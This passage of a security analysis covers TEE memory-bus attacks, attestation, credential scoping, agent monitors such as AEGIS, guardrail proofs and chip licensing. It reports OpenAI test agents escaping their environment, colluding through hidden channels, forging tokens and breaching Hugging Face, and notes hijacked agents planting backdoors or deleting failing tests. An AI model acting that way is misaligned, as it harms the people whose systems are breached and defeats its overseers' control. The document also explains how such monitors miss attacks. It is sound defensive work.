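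The key server's log may reveal a theft. If the company has rented four machines and the log shows five key releases, somebody has an extra copy. But the log looks normal if a dishonest provider answers the challenge in place of a machine it was supposed to start.

### Intel and AMD's position

Intel responded that its memory encryption is not meant to protect against WireTap and Battering RAM. If an attacker has physical access, the encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel had published this limit in 2021, so it declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier normally given to a security flaw. It held the same position after TEE.fail. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation.

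Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let any machine join from anywhere if it presents a valid report. BuilderNet, one of the systems Chuang and colleagues targeted, uses TDX to protect work on Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) similarly describes a TEE's purpose as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data.

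The vendors stated the limit beforehand, so the attacks don't contradict their specifications. But their customers understandably expected more, because Intel's TDX white paper lists the capture of memory contents among the "limited forms" of physical attack that TDX helps to resist, and excludes only replay. The company in the example wanted a design that works even if the machine's owner is dishonest, and these chips cannot provide one by themselves.

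### Proof of where the machine is

If a chip is safe only in a guarded building, the company needs evidence that the chip is in one, and an ordinary report contains none. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and run it in a basement. The resulting TDX report looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, said "We don't know where the hardware is" in an interview republished in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

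Several organisations are adding this evidence, and most of the changes made in 2026 are of this kind. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular chip belongs to a named owner. The three work at Intel, which has also released open-source tools to create and check such statements. In the running example:

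1. The cloud provider, or a service acting for it, signs a statement linking the chip's identity number to the provider's name for a stated period.
2. The verifier receives the statement along with the machine's report and checks that both contain the same identity number.
3. It passes the owner's name to the key server, which releases the key only if the company has approved that owner.

The statement reduces the number of chips whose keys are useful to a thief, from every chip of that type in the world to those of one provider. It identifies the chip's owner but not the building the chip is in, so the company still has to trust the provider to keep its chips in guarded places. It also does not expose a forgery made with the key of an endorsed chip.

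Old servers are a weak point because the draft has no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default. If a provider sells a server after three years, the buyer could extract its key and use it with a statement valid for two more years. A factory reset before the sale gives the chip a new identity, which the old statement doesn't cover. But someone who copied the key before the reset can keep using the old identity and statement. The draft advises issuers to keep validity periods short, and the company could refuse any statement more than a few months old.

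The Ritual engineer compared what hosts offered in 2026.

| Host | Proof that the machine is the host's own | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes, in the report itself | No protection against an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, a separate chain of signatures | Outsiders can't match Microsoft's layer beneath the customer's system to its published source code |
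| Google Cloud | Only for its managed container service | Ordinary confidential virtual machines have no such proof |
| OVH, OpenMetal | No | A report looks the same as one from a private garage |

Google was reportedly working on a link between reports and its own machines.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *Mind the Gap* present another method, Data Center Execution Assurance, which requires evidence from both the chip maker and the data-centre operator. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, has people confirm in person that a provider controls particular hardware. This works when a provider won't sign anything, but it is slow because somebody has to check each processor.

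### Tamper protection, revocation and better encryption

Guards and locks matter more once the attack equipment costs $1,000 and the attack takes minutes. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and considers Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres comparable. An attacker would have to bring in an interposer, fit it to a server and leave without anyone noticing. Locked cages, seals, and cases that erase keys when someone opens them add obstacles. These measures restrain outsiders and individual employees, but not an owner who controls the guards and the seals. A third party would have to inspect the seals to protect against the owner.

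Intel can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, and verifiers then reject reports signed with it. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a forged report looks genuine. The theft may even predate the machine's installation. Elod's question on Intel's user forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, raises the case of a second-hand processor whose key someone extracted months earlier. Revocation works reasonably well for repository access because it blocks the next renewal, but it usually comes too late to protect weights because the thief needs only one successful release.

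Better memory encryption would remove the cause. *TEE Anchor* explains that the older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because the encrypted data changed with every write, even when the content stayed the same. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped this design to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The weights in the example are already about 270 times the old limit. Intel has told Chuang's team that microcode cannot alter the encryption engine in existing processors, so a fix requires new chips.

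Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data, so it does little against WireTap or TEE.fail, which obtain secrets by observing data without changing it.

### Limiting what one machine receives

The company can also assume that some machine will eventually leak, and so avoid sharing one master key among all its machines. On Secret Network, all the validators, the machines that run the network, shared one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

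The coding agent's token already covers only one repository. Weights are harder to divide because the model needs all of them to answer. The company could place half the layers with one provider and half with another so that neither has the complete model, but generating each word would then require sending data between them. The company can more easily use a different data key for each model and send its most valuable model only to the safest sites.

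Adding operators has opposite effects on secrecy and correctness. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. If ten of them hold the same weights, the chance that at least one is dishonest is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

If three operators run the same calculation and the company compares the results, a false result passes unnoticed only if all three are dishonest, a chance of one in a million. The comparison works for a test suite, which should give the same result each time, but less well for a language model, whose answers can differ even when every operator is honest.

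Cryptographic methods can compute on data that no single machine can read. Forough and colleagues estimate that these methods take 100 to 10,000 times as long as ordinary computing, which is too slow for a large model that has to respond while people wait.

### A cloud provider, a customer's server room and an anonymous host

| | Large cloud provider | Customer's own server room | Anonymous host |
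|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the case | A small number of supervised staff | The customer's staff and contractors | An unknown owner |
| Value of proof of location | High, if the provider signs it | Low, because the location is the problem | None available |
| Main remaining danger | An insider or a government order | The customer copies the weights | A forged report |
| What the company can reasonably send | Most weights and narrow tokens | Weights whose loss it could survive | Public data, and work whose results it can check |

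A large provider has little reason to attack its own customers, because one exposed case could cost it far more than any set of weights is worth. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware until 2025, says people should not expect confidential computing to remove the need to trust the host. She sees its purpose as making it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. The Ritual engineer is less optimistic and notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that can forbid the provider from telling its customer. It is unclear whether a government could make a provider attack its own TEEs. A company that fears this should keep its most valuable weights on machines it owns.

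For the bank that licenses the company's model, an ownership statement would only confirm that the bank has the chip. The bank has a contract and a reputation to lose, and the company knows whom to sue, but none of this physically prevents copying. Equipment that a third party installs, seals and manages would protect the model better if that party also controls who may open it. If the company runs its own model in its own server room, the operator and the owner of the secrets are the same, and the remaining danger comes from its staff and from intruders.

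If a host is anonymous, the company can't trust its report and has no one to hold responsible. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so. If the company ran its coding agent on an anonymous host, it could send public code and rerun the tests itself afterwards, but it should not send the repository token or the key to the weights.

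## What do the controls achieve when the agent itself is hijacked or exceeds its task?

Suppose the provider is honest and its chips are sound, but the coding agent reads a bug report containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them. Every check described so far still passes, including the one at renewal.

When an agent is hijacked or exceeds its task, only its permissions limit the damage. The table applies to the settings described so far: a policy check that allows pushes to the branch fix-318, a sandbox without a network connection, and human review before a change reaches the main branch.

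| What the attacker wants | Can the agent do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a backdoor in the fix | Yes | Writing and pushing code is its task |
| Run code on the company's build servers | Yes, if they test every new branch automatically | The push starts the tests |
| Send source code to an outsider | Not directly | The sandbox has no network, but a web search tool would open a route |
| Change the main branch | Only if a reviewer approves | The repository service enforces the review |
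| Write to another repository | No | The token covers only one |
| Copy the weights | No | The agent's tools and scripts cannot reach them |
| Keep write access after the task | No | The issuer stops renewing the token |

The risks in the first two rows are serious. A reviewer who reads a 400-line fix may miss one altered line, and build servers often hold credentials of their own. The company can reduce the second risk by keeping secrets off any server that tests unreviewed branches. Each "no" holds only if the software enforcing it has no exploitable flaw.

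An agent can do similar damage without an attacker, for instance by deleting a failing test so that its fix appears to work. The permissions limit what the agent can do regardless of why it does it.

### Comparing behaviour with the task

One response is to keep watching the agent after the machine has passed its checks. *Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS, a system for scientific computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage. An agent on such a cluster inherits its user's credentials, so if the user belongs to projects A, B and C, an agent started for project A can read the data of all three. The agent also has an encrypted connection to its model provider, which it could use to send data out unnoticed if it were hijacked.

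AEGIS works as follows:

1. Before the job starts, someone sets a profile of what the agent may do. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. A user can write it by hand, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
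2. A monitor in each machine's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, makes a connection or starts a program.
3. Every second, the monitoring software signs its records and sends them to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the records with the profile. It also compares agents with each other and raises an alert if one writes to a location that another reads soon afterwards.
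5. Depending on the severity, AEGIS slows the agent down, withdraws its access to files, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes the credentials.

The researchers tested four classes of attack, one example of each, on a single server.

| Attack | How it works | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Through shared files | Someone plants instructions in data the agent will read | 68 bytes |
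| Through a shared machine | Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder | 50 bytes |
| Through a tool | A compromised tool returns instructions with its results | 519 bytes |
| Through several agents | One agent leaves data where a second collects it and sends it out | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, after a median of half a second. The delay was half a second because the monitor reported once a second and the researchers started each attack midway between reports. When the monitor reported every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds.

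AEGIS detects a forbidden connection only after it opens, so some data has already left. In simulated versions of the first three attacks, the stolen data totalled 68, 50 and 519 bytes, the same amounts as in the table, so the real attacks had probably sent everything before AEGIS reacted. These amounts are small, but over a connection of ten gigabits a second an attacker could send 625 MB in half a second. A check that blocks a forbidden connection before it opens would prevent this, and the paper suggests such checks for selected resources.

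The simulation also tested AEGIS with parts removed. The full system caught all four attacks, but without its list of known attack patterns it missed the compromised tool. Attackers can evade such a list by rewording their instructions, a weakness the paper criticises in other defences. Removing any one of three other specialised checks also let one attack through, and a profile that listed only file paths caught none. A strict sandbox, file auditing and a network monitor each caught two.

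AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9%

at 95% confidence. An agent that makes 200 calls would then trigger about 14 false alarms, some of which might suspend its job. The tests are too small to show whether AEGIS would be tolerable in daily use.

On the rented machine, a monitor like this would detect a script that opened the weight file or contacted an unknown address, but it would miss the backdoor in the fix, because any reasonable profile for the task would include pushing code to fix-318.

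### Is "attestation" the right word?

AEGIS borrows the form of remote attestation, with signed evidence, random challenges and a separate verifier. The paper also cites precedents for a wider meaning of attestation, including a 2004 proposal to attest properties of a program's behaviour instead of its hash, and later work on attesting a running system.

The evidence in AEGIS has no hardware root of trust. The design assumes a trustworthy kernel, monitor and scheduler, so an administrator who controls the machine could sign false records. The evidence also covers observed actions, whereas a measurement identifies the software that started, so "signed monitoring" would be a more accurate term than "attestation". The company could bring AEGIS closer to attestation by including the monitor and its profile in the launcher's measurements, so that the hardware report showed which monitor had started.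 Even then, a clean record would mean only that the agent had stayed within its profile, which a hijacked agent can do.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

Hardware can also attest that a safety check ran on an individual answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of customers who use somebody else's agent and cannot tell whether its developer runs the advertised safety filter, or guardrail.

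The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a small program and starts that program in a TEE, which measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so its prompts stay secret. For each request x and response r, the program asks the TEE to sign its measurement together with Hash(x, r). The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, and recomputes the hash. In simulated attacks, these checks detected all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered responses.

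Jin and colleagues tried this with an agent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using one guardrail for harmful content and another for factual errors. Running the guardrails and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. The paper gives an average of 34%, which matches the two measurements for the content guardrail, but all four measurements average 30%. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents, or about $140 instead of $8 for a full month, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

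Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should present the result as proof of safety, for three reasons.

- **The guardrail makes mistakes.** In their tests, the content guardrail recognised 54% of unsafe messages and missed the other 46%.
- **A dishonest developer can work around it.** The code is public, so the developer can search for harmful responses that pass.
- **The surrounding program may have flaws.** If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest limiting what the developer loads to prompts that cannot execute.

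The experiment's content guardrail was a language model, Llama Guard 3, which ran on an outside service. The TEE therefore proved only that the program had called that service, and the customer still had to trust the service to run the right model.

In the running example, the company could use such a proof to show a customer that its policy check examined a particular tool call. The company would gain little from the proof, since it already knows from attestation that the check is running. If the check permits a push to fix-318, the proof will be valid even if the push is malicious.

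### Credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion shows how credentials perform when agents exceed their task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Some joined even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

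No outsider had hijacked the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898 test tasks, that no model had ever solved. Messages from other agents then drew models further from their goals, much as a malicious document might. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content affected was five datasets, along with technical records of search queries. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

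OpenAI had given many test workloads the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents used it to leave each other messages, without exploiting any flaw. In June, they also turned it into an administrator's credential by forging a token, which the service accepted despite its invalid signature. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July, agents had set up another channel, and METR says permission to install packages was enough to do this. A shorter expiry time would not have helped, since the agents were the credential's intended users. The service needed to keep each agent's activity separate.

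On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, all with write access, and shared them with the other agents. Key-bound tokens would have been useless without their private keys. Expiry might have helped too, but OpenAI's report gives neither the date the tokens leaked nor their intended lifetime.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server disclosed its configuration, including production credentials. The credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later, and an agent elsewhere used one to read protected data. A fifteen-minute token would have expired before it reached the board. But other agents repeated the disclosure, so they could have obtained fresh tokens. Binding the credentials to a key that the server never disclosed would have stopped their use elsewhere.

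Two agents used a server's own credentials, and how far each got depended on what those credentials allowed. One obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about the server and its workloads, but the cluster refused its attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets. The other used a service-account token, the credential that a program in the cluster uses, to read a secret belonging to an access management tool. That secret revealed about 54 clusters and gave the agent broad read access to one of them.

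Hugging Face appears to have acknowledged this problem. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) says Hugging Face's timeline includes its own mistakes in assigning permissions. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a single secret contained 136 keys, so permission to read it gave access to many systems. Both are posts by companies that sell security products.

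On the evening of 11 July, agents copied a key for joining Hugging Face's private network. Almost 27 hours later, they used it to connect an outside machine, which then reached private source code. This is the clearest case for attestation, because a network that admitted only approved machines would have refused the outside one. A one-hour expiry would also have disabled that copy before they used it, though the agents might have been able to take another.

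Expiring tokens don't protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign new ones. Agents used signing material from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a 731 MB private file. On 13 July, they also stole the signing key of OpenAI's package service. Six days later, agents based on another model found that key among leftover files and created a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode. Replacing OpenAI's key every day would have made the leftover copy useless. Keeping it in a chip that signs tokens but never releases the key would have prevented the copying, although an intruder could still have requested signatures.

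The table gives a judgement for each credential, on the assumption that the service enforces the control correctly.

| Credential | Expiry | Key binding | Narrower scope | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared package credential | No | No | Yes, if the service also separates agents | No: approved workloads used it |
| Leaked user tokens | Unknown: ages and lifetimes not given | Yes | In part: a read-only token cannot publish files | Yes, but every user's computer would have to attest |
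| Production credentials used elsewhere | In part: agents could copy new ones | Yes | Unknown: full permissions not given | Yes |
| Service-account token used on the server | No | No | Yes | No: start-up measurements would not change |
| Private network key | In part | Yes, if the private key is stored elsewhere | Unlikely: a key for joining the network must let a machine join | Yes |
| Stolen signing keys | Only if the keys themselves expire | No: a forger can name any key | In part: fewer services could trust each key | Only if services also check a separate verifier's result |

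Key binding and attestation work well in the rows where agents carried a credential to another machine, but fail where agents used it from the machine it belonged to. In those cases, only the credential's scope limits what the agents can do. Scope also mattered at the package service. On 9 July, the service issued anonymous tokens valid for a year, but the agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. They became administrators four days later through a separate flaw in the service.

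### Revocation and the changes that followed

The published dates show how much revocation depends on detection. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the attackers' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. By 16 July, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. The disclosure does not give a revocation time for each credential, so readers cannot calculate from it how long each stolen copy worked.

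OpenAI's package service failed late on 4 July, and OpenAI revoked agents' credentials the next day, but it did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI found. OpenAI's report confirms this for only two. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud secret store and created an administrator account, which OpenAI deleted about eight hours later.

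Most of the changes OpenAI announced in August concern isolation:

- Research systems may connect only to approved destinations, and high-risk workloads may not reach the internet even through another service.
- Untrusted code runs in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach.
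- Monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and staff are to halt an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

OpenAI says, based on its own retrospective analysis, that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The report calls least privilege and strong authentication vital but sets no maximum lifetime for credentials and announces neither key-bound tokens nor attestation. Isolation was a sensible priority, since the agents needed a route to the internet to use Hugging Face's credentials. But isolation does not address what happens the next time an agent finds such a route and a working token. Hugging Face also introduced stricter rules on what may start in its clusters, which is closer to what a signed launcher does.

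### Can permissions be narrow enough?

The argument for relying on permissions is that they limit harm even if every hijacking attempt succeeds. L3M, the Amazon harness described earlier, starts by assuming that every attempt will succeed. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the July intrusion depended mostly on exposed service credentials, and that the remedy is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring.

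Training and instructions offer a weaker guarantee than access controls. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined, and one agent with a signing key can do great harm. If their tokens covered only a single branch, even a thousand hijacked agents could change only that branch, provided the controls held.

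Controls can also fail. The July agents repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in the package service that stood between them and the internet. OpenAI concludes that no single control deserves full trust and that several should work independently. The coding agent's permissions partly meet this standard. If the policy check on the rented machine fails, the repository service still limits the token to one repository and requires a review before any change to the main branch.

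The opposing argument is that useful agents need permissions broad enough to do serious harm. *Attestation is All You Need* points out that scientific agents need files, tools and outside services to work, so a sandbox cannot simply remove them. In L3M's tests, the agent solved fewer tasks when its tools were limited. PORTICO likewise blocked some legitimate work when it withdrew permissions early.

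The coding agent is an easy case because it needs only one repository. Suppose the company also wants an agent that responds to outages at night and can restart any of the company's 60 services. A permanent credential for all 60 would let a hijacked agent stop every service within seconds. The issuer could instead grant access to one service at a time, for fifteen minutes each, and only when a separate monitoring system reports a fault in that service. Even if an attacker could fake the faults, stopping all 60 services would take about 15 hours, long enough for staff to notice.

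This arrangement can slow recovery. If one fault affects ten services, the agent needs two and a half hours to restart them all, unless a person approves a wider permission. The agent must also read logs from many services to find the cause, and those logs may contain customers' data or forgotten passwords. Narrow write access does not stop a hijacked agent from leaking what it reads, so the company would also have to remove secrets from the logs and restrict the agent's network connections.

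## Can permission to run a model expire on hardware someone else owns?

The repository service can end the coding agent's write access by refusing its next request, because the token works only there. Suppose the bank that runs the company's model in its own data centre has a one-year licence. When the year ends, the weights are already in the memory of the bank's GPUs, and the only software that could stop the model runs on the bank's machine.

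For a permission to expire on the bank's machine, the machine needs a clock or counter that the bank cannot change and storage that the bank cannot return to an earlier state. The model must also be unable to run without checking the permission. If a separate program does the checking, the bank can delete that program.

Clocks are a weak point because many TEEs get the time from the host. Suppose the launcher is set to erase the weights after 24 hours without a renewal. If the bank slows the host's clock so that it advances only one hour a day, the launcher won't erase the weights for 24 days. A counter inside the chip is easier to protect, so the most detailed designs limit the amount of computation instead of setting a date.

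### An offline licence, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that works even for a chip with no internet connection. The issuer, such as a regulator, signs a small file containing the chip's identity, an allowance in clock cycles and a serial number. The owner can request the file by email and carry it to the machine.

Suppose chip 5017 runs at a billion cycles a second and receives licence 12, with an allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles.

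1. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which is in its firmware, and confirms that the licence names chip 5017.
2. It compares the serial number with the highest one it has used, 11. Since 12 is higher, it accepts the licence and stores 12.
3. It adds 10¹⁵ to its meter and starts work.
4. The meter falls by one with each cycle and reaches zero after a million seconds, about 11.6 days.
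5. The chip stops and looks for a new licence.

| Licence offered next | Decision |
|---|---|
| 12, for chip 5017 | Refuse: already used |
| 13, for chip 5018 | Refuse: wrong chip |
| 13, for chip 5017, with the allowance raised to 10¹⁸ after signing | Refuse: signature does not match |
| 13, for chip 5017 | Accept |

The scheme fails if the owner can reset the stored number. The owner copies the chip's memory while the stored number is 11, uses licence 12, and then writes the old copy back. The chip then accepts licence 12 again. The owner can run the chip for years on one licence by repeating this every 12 days. Signing the stored record doesn't help, because the old record also has a valid signature.

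Petrie's main remedy is to record used licences in fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip has 50 unused bits and burns one per licence, each licence must last about 37 days for the chip to work for five years. The chip could therefore keep running for up to about 37 days after the issuer withdraws approval.

Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence that contains that number. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) combines this with an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so restarting the chip only erases any allowance the owner had left.

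An owner might also tamper with the meter. If it records only one cycle in ten, a licence lasts 116 days. In the 2024 design, the chip could compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. Stockpiling licences is easier than tampering, since an owner who saves ten can also run the chip for 116 days after the issuer stops sending them. The issuer can prevent this by withholding new licences until an attestation report shows that the chip has used the earlier ones. If the issuer sends licences one at a time, it can use its calendar to set the end date to within about 12 days of running time, and the chip needs no clock.

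### What the main proposals would restrict

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that runs only programs carrying a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. It suggests using this hardware for "Mortal AI", a program with an expiry date enforced by a clock in the hardware, and "Throttled AI", which needs a steady supply of digital tokens from, say, a regulator. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more. The paper gives each idea only a sentence or two and leaves open how to prove that hardware can detect every physical attack.

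Two reports from January 2024 focus on exported chips. One of them, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module for data-centre chips. The module would block a chip that lacked current firmware or, where the rules require one, a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

The other report, from RAND, proposes adding logic that caps a chip's operations, memory accesses and data transfers at values set by a licence. NVIDIA's H100 already counts all three, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari considers the existing counters weak against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging.

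*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal. Its design, called a flexHEG, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything entering or leaving the chip. This processor could require a current licence only for computations above a certain size. It could also block the chip if the owner fails to install a firmware update every three months, so permission to use the chip would expire without updates even if the rule being enforced was not about licences.

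Little of this exists yet. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cited an earlier finding that no functional prototypes existed. CNAS had estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari adds another four years for enough chips to carry the mechanism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licences in parallel. CNAS notes that some commercial products already use operating licences for hardware, but making one withstand an owner who attacks it is still an unsolved problem.

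Legislation has focused on where chips are. The US Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

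Location checks are further along than licences. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that a method based on signal delay has been demonstrated on H100s. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds is no more than 300 km away. Eastland reports that NVIDIA will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

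Knowing a chip's location gives an issuer a reason to refuse a licence, but it does not stop the chip from running. The Act could eventually lead to controls that do. According to PolicyRisk's analysis, *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would spend a year assessing further mechanisms, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and could then require some of them within two years.

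### Three ways to write the bank's licence

The company could require the bank's machine to renew its decryption key online. The launcher would contact the company's key server every day and erase the key and the weights if the server refused renewal. To avoid relying on the bank's clock, the launcher could instead request renewal after every 100,000 answers. A restart would not let the bank avoid renewal, because the launcher would have to obtain the key again before loading the model.

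An offline chip licence would work as described above, with the company or a regulator issuing it. It restricts the chip and not the model, so when the allowance ran out, the bank would be unable to use that chip for any other work either.

The company could also encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design would let weights leave a device only in encrypted form, readable only by chosen other devices. It is safest to encrypt the key to the weights separately for each chip. A single secret shared by every chip of one type would repeat the weakness that exposed Secret Network. Encryption alone doesn't make permission expire, because a chip that can decrypt the weights today can still decrypt them in ten years, so the company would have to combine it with a licence or a compulsory update.

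| | Key renewed online | Offline chip licence | File tied to certain chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs out | Permission to keep the key | The chip's allowance of computation | Nothing |
| What it blocks | This model on this machine | All work on this chip | This model on other chips |
| Contact with the issuer | At every renewal | Every few days or weeks, by any route | None after delivery |
| How the bank could defeat it | Break the TEE | Alter the chip or reset its counter | Extract a chip's key |
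| Parts available in 2026 | TEEs and key servers | Ordinary firmware security, but no proven lock | TEEs with attested key release |

Online renewal makes sense for the bank because the parts exist and a data centre normally has a reliable connection. The offline licence suits a regulator who cares about the total computing power in a country and doesn't know which models people will run.

### Weights that someone has already copied

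None of these designs can recall an unencrypted copy of the model. Suppose a bank employee breaks the TEE on the third day of the licence and copies the 140 GB of decrypted weights. Only the launcher enforced the expiry date, and the copy does not include the launcher, so any machine with two 80 GB GPUs can run the model indefinitely after the licence ends. Tegmark and Omohundro's "Mortal AI" has the same limit, because it would expire only on hardware built to check the date.

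Copies of a model can also spread beyond the people licensed to run it. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to one of its language models, the weights leaked within a week and then circulated on a file-sharing network. Even a seven-day licence would not have stopped the people who downloaded them from running the model.

Expiry does shorten the time in which someone can make the copy. If the bank has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in each year that it holds them, a five-year licence carries a risk of

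1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%,

compared with 2% for one year. The gain depends on the launcher actually erasing the weights when the licence ends.

A chip licence could still hinder someone with a stolen model, because the model needs a chip to run on. This works only if nearly every suitable chip requires a licence and the issuer can tell that the applicant plans to use stolen weights. The second condition is hard to meet because running a stolen model looks much like running a legitimate one.

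### Tampering with the chip

The physical attacks described earlier extracted private keys from processors. An offline licence avoids that danger because the chip needs only the issuer's public key. That key cannot be used to forge licences, so an attacker has to alter the chip itself.

Petrie's 2025 design makes licence checks laborious to disable by spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls an essential operation, such as routing data. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks use 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker must disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and the most common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the features of modern AI chips.

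Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, which is a reasonable target for a regulator concerned about large training runs. It helps the company much less, because the bank needs to unlock only two GPUs to keep using the model. An attack that costs $100,000 a chip would be far too expensive for 10,000 chips, but the bank might be willing to pay $200,000 to unlock two.

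A flexHEG would respond to tampering by erasing its secrets, and could also destroy the chip. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that attackers could use this response to cause outages. For example, someone with physical access could drill into a working machine to disable it.

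Ansari argues for a lower standard, hardware that shows if it has been tampered with, along with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The bank might accept an annual inspection as a condition of its licence, but a smuggler would not, so this standard works only where inspectors can find the chips and get access to them.

### Outages and lost keys

If the chip cannot get a new licence, legitimate work stops as well. Petrie (2025) recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. As with tokens, longer lifetimes also mean that access takes longer to withdraw. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an option in which a chip with an expired licence runs at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. At the bank, a slow model might still answer urgent requests while staff restored the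 connection.

Power cuts are a problem for the design whose allowance starts at zero, because every block on every chip in the data centre needs its own new licence at once when the electricity returns. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences a day for each block. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, in normal operation.

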